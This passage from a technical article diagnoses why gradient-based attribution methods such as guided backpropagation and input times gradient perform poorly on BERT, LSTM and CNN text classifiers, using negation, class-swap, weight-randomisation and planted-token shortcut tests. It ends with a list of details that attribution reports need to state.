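| Strong and negative | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strong, with random signs | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Values cancel within each word | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gradient close to zero | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
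| Scores are pure noise | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

If negating the scores lifts the result from below random to above it, the scores contained the information but had the wrong sign, often because the software explained the loss instead of the class score. If both the original and negated orders are below random, the marked words are probably in the middle of the ranking. Using the L2 norm then distinguishes cancellation from a vanishing gradient, because it fixes only cancellation.

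Real data will mix these cases, and a network that relied on unmarked words would produce the same pattern as a vanishing gradient. Wrong signs could also come from layer normalisation. One check is to hold the normaliser constant in the backward pass, as Ali and colleagues did, and see whether the signed scores improve.

The test should negate the scores for the whole dataset at once, not text by text, because picking the better of the original and reversed orders for each six-word text would raise the average precision of random scores from 0.527 to 0.684. It is also safer to choose the sign on half of the texts and measure the result on the other half.

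Rationale consistency depends only on how far apart two networks' scores are. Negating all the scores leaves those distances unchanged, so negation isn't a useful test here, and a sign error shared by both networks can't explain the correlation of −0.102 for input times gradient on BERT.

### 4. Guided and plain gradients under the same settings

A fair comparison of the plain gradient with guided backpropagation uses the same reduction and treatment of signs for both, with dropout switched off. In Captum, the plain gradient returns absolute values by default and guided backpropagation always keeps its signs, so matching them requires turning off the absolute values.

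Identical scores mean that the altered ReLU rule never ran or had nothing to block. That is expected for BERT, which has no ReLUs. For a network that does have them, there are two quick ways to check the software:

- After a run, the current code of Captum still keeps a list (`backward_hooks`) of the places where it attached the altered rule. If the list is empty, it found no ReLU components.
- The earlier example ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x) has a plain gradient of −1 and a guided score of +2 at x = 1. Program it with ReLUs written in the same way as in the network under test. If guided backpropagation returns −1, the altered rule did not run.

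If guided backpropagation and the plain gradient give different scores, comparing their performance can help show whether guided backpropagation's altered rule causes a shortfall. It does only if the plain gradient, processed in the same way, performs better. If both perform equally badly, the cause is something they share.

### 5. Another class

One test is to compute the scores for a second class and compare them with the first set. Sixt and colleagues did this for 200 photographs, using the true class and a random one. They measured the similarity of the two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. They count guided backpropagation among the methods that lose information about the later layers. The SSIM was very close to 1 for those methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

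Scores that barely change can't explain the network's choice of class. For guided backpropagation, they would suggest that the altered rule is causing the failure. A large change does not show that the scores are right.

On text, this test needs signed scores. In a two-class network the two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites and the L2 scores are the same for both classes, however good the method is. Signed scores from the plain gradient or input times gradient should be exact opposites for the two classes, and if they aren't, the code has an error. Guided scores may not be opposites even in correct code, because the guided rule blocks different units for each class.

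### 6. Random weights, layer by layer

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change the scores. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this test for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps from output to input, and compared the scores after each step with the originals. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

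The plain gradient's maps changed as expected. Guided backpropagation's maps did not change on any network, however many layers were random. For input times gradient, the rank correlation between the old and new absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation between the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

The input itself can produce this split. Suppose a share q of an image's pixels is exactly zero, the rest are equally bright, and two unrelated sets of random numbers stand in for the gradients before and after randomisation. The products are zero at the same pixels both times, so the expected rank correlation between their absolute values is

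3q / (3q + (1 − q)²)

For q = 0.8, a plausible share for a digit on a black background, the expected absolute correlation is 0.98. The signed products have an expected correlation of 0 if the random numbers are equally likely to be negative or positive. Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied fixed inputs by random vectors, and concluded that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when many pixels are zero. We therefore can't conclude much from a high absolute correlation until we compare it with the value that random multipliers would give.

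A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation's maps changed this time, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Input times gradient's maps again changed mainly in the signs of their scores.

Even the plain gradient can show outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. That pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the gradient changes there too and the edge appears in the map. A map that follows an object's outline therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned anything about the object.

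Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in this study's original code had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when the early layers were randomised. The main finding still held, because in their own version the maps stayed the same after they randomised the last layer. They also noticed that random weights sometimes flipped the sign of a whole map for two other methods, so they compared each new map with both the original and its negative. Otherwise, a map that had only changed sign would have looked like a real change.

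Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that the randomisation test partly measures the effect of multiplying by the input. On Inception, removing this multiplication from integrated gradients almost halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps. But Spearman's correlation fell to about zero after the first randomisation with or without the multiplication, so whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. They recommend looking at explanations both with and without the multiplication.

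In the text version of the test, the integrated-gradients scores for BERT changed as soon as the top layer was randomized, again with or without the multiplication, and their median cosine similarity to the original scores was near zero. The experiment used ten random trials per layer but only a few texts and one attribution method, so we can't infer from it how guided backpropagation or input times gradient would behave on text.

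A method that returned new random numbers every time would pass this test, so failing it is more informative than passing. However, a method can fail because the input dominates its scores rather than because it ignores the weights.

An untrained network also makes a second baseline for MAP. On film reviews with the LSTM, Atanasova and colleagues report a MAP of 0.110 for input times gradient with the L2 reduction, well above the 0.079 for random scores. But the same method gets 0.107 on an untrained LSTM, so almost none of the agreement with annotators comes from training.

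### Networks whose evidence is known

None of these tests shows which words a network used, but *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* describes a way to know this in advance. The experimenter adds new tokens to some of the training texts and makes them determine the label. In the simplest version, one token means "positive" and another means "negative". In a second version, these tokens count only if a third token is also present, and in another the label depends on the order of two tokens.

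Two checks establish that the trained network relies on the planted tokens. The network should classify nearly all texts correctly when only those tokens determine the label, and a network trained on the original texts should do no better than guessing on those texts. In the experiments, the networks trained with planted tokens classified at least 99.7% of texts correctly.

The next table shows precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranked at the top (first for one token, in the first two places for a pair). "Context" means that the label token counts only if the extra token is present. The table leaves out the experiments on comments labelled for toxicity.

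| Network | Score | Sentences: one token | Sentences: context | Sentences: order | Reviews: one token | Reviews: context | Reviews: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT | Gradient, signed mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BERT | Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LSTM | Gradient, L2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
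| LSTM | Gradient, signed mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| LSTM | Input times gradient | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The best method depends on both the network and the shortcut. The L2 norm of the gradient is excellent on BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only about half of the tokens in a two-token shortcut. Input times gradient is poor on BERT. On the LSTM, it is perfect for a one-token shortcut but drops to 0.35 when a token's meaning depends on another token in a long review.

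On BERT, input times gradient is much better than random at ranking a planted token first, but worse on average rank. With one planted token in the review sentences, it ranks that token first in 29% of texts, compared with about 5% for a random ranking. Yet the token's average rank is 17, compared with about 12 or 13 for a random ranking. In the 71% of texts where the token isn't ranked first, its average rank must therefore be about 23.5. The sentences average only 20 tokens, or a few more once BERT has split up rare words and added its own markers, so in those texts the planted token must usually be at or near the bottom.

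We would expect this pattern from wrong signs. Human rationales can't be the cause because the test doesn't use any, and the network certainly used the token. A vanishing gradient would have put the token near the middle. The signs also seem to be wrong more often than right on these sentences, as they would have to be to explain the deletion results of Madsen and colleagues. Negating the scores should put the token first in most texts, but the study doesn't report that test.

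In the same study, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path, improved on input times gradient only when the path had a suitable starting point. When the path started from a vector of zeros, the two methods had equal precision on BERT in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Starting from the mask token's embedding raised the precision of integrated gradients from 0.29 to 0.71 on sentences with one planted token.

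Planted tokens are unusually strong and simple evidence, so a method that finds them may still miss ordinary evidence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* recommends repeating the procedure for every new combination of task and network.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, remove the remaining uncertainty about what the network does by writing its weights by hand. They calculate the correct scores by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and measure each method's mean squared error. The tests isolate one kind of behaviour at a time:

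| What the network computes | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A sum in which one input changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| A sum in which one input can cancel another | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| A result that depends on an input being zero | 11.899 | 0.000 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 |

Input times gradient is exact for the weighted sum, as the linear argument predicts. It fails completely when an input of zero matters, such as a heart rate of zero in a medical classifier, because multiplying by zero always gives a score of zero. When one input cancels another, the hidden gradients go to zero, so both inputs score zero.

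These errors may be larger than those that occur in practice. When Lee and colleagues trained a network to compute OR instead of setting its weights by hand, the error of input times gradient fell from 3.287 to 0.066, though integrated gradients still had a lower error of 0.034. The published comparison doesn't include guided backpropagation or random scores, so it shows where input times gradient goes wrong but not whether it does worse than random scores.

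### A diagnosis of the BERT and CNN results

Atanasova and colleagues published tables with enough data to apply some of the tests to e-SNLI, where random scores have a MAP of 0.297. "Guided" and "input" mean the MAP of guided backpropagation and the MAP of input times gradient.

| Test | BERT | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores, as given | Guided 0.340, input 0.356 | Guided 0.269, input 0.435 |
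| Averaged scores, negated | Not reported | Not reported |
| Absolute value of the mean | Not reported | Not reported |
| L2 reduction | Guided 0.615, input 0.624 | Guided 0.600, input 0.580 |
| Plain gradient, L2 | 0.615 | 0.600 |
| Another class | Not reported | Not reported |
| Averaged scores, untrained network | Guided 0.281, input 0.280 | Guided 0.299, input 0.294 |

The good L2 results on BERT rule out a vanishing gradient and faulty human annotations as the main cause, and the absence of ReLUs rules out guided backpropagation's altered ReLU rule. The remaining candidates are wrong signs and cancellation within words, and layer normalisation could cause either. Testing the negated scores and the absolute value of the mean would distinguish between them, and holding the normaliser constant would show whether layer normalisation was responsible.

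A small shift of the marked words towards either the middle or the bottom of the ranking would be enough to produce the CNN's MAP of 0.269 for guided backpropagation. In a text of 27 words with 5 marked, the average precision is 0.21 if the marked words are exactly in the middle and 0.12 if they are at the bottom. Negating the scores should raise the MAP above the random 0.297 if the marked words tend towards the bottom, but leave it below random if they tend towards the middle.

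On the CNN, guided and plain gradients match on other measures too, which is more evidence that the altered rule never ran there. With the L2 reduction, they have the same MAP on untrained networks (0.339) and the same rationale consistency (0.819). In the check that compares two texts on one network, they have the same correlation (0.391) and p-value (1.7 × 10⁻⁹⁸). On BERT, however, that check gives 0.027 for the plain gradient and 0.404 for guided backpropagation. The two should be the same there, so one of these numbers is probably a mistake.

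Averaging the plain gradient with its signs kept would show whether the altered rule ran. If the rule never ran, the MAP should be 0.340 on BERT and 0.269 on the CNN, apart from any randomness left in the calculation. If the CNN's MAP is clearly different, the rule ran there, and the difference measures its effect.

Two of the tests need new experiments. No table compares scores for different classes, and the results for untrained networks come from randomising the whole network at once. Those results show whether training raised or lowered the MAP, but not how much the scores themselves changed or which layers mattered.

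### What a report of attribution results must state

Much of this detective work would have been unnecessary if the original report had included a few more details. Anyone who publishes attribution results should state:

- **The output explained.** This is a raw class score, a probability or a loss, for either the correct or the predicted class.
- **The layer.** For BERT, the gradient at the word vector, at the sum of the three embeddings and after normalisation can give three different rankings.
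- **The reduction.** "Averaged" is ambiguous if it could refer to the gradient alone or to its product with the input.
- **The treatment of signs, and when it happens.** For a word with the values 0.5, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.4, the mean of the absolute values is 0.45 and the absolute value of the mean is 0.
- **The library, its version and any changed settings.** Lee and colleagues found that Captum's version of DeepLIFT normalised the scores in a different case from the one the original paper recommends. On one of their hand-built networks, the default settings gave an error of 62.9, and following the paper brought it down to zero. For guided backpropagation, the report should also say how the network's code calls its ReLUs.
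- **The baseline.** A report should say how the random scores were made, how many shuffles and trained networks the interval covers, and whether each network had its own baseline. For integrated gradients, "baseline" also means the starting point of the path, which needs its own entry.
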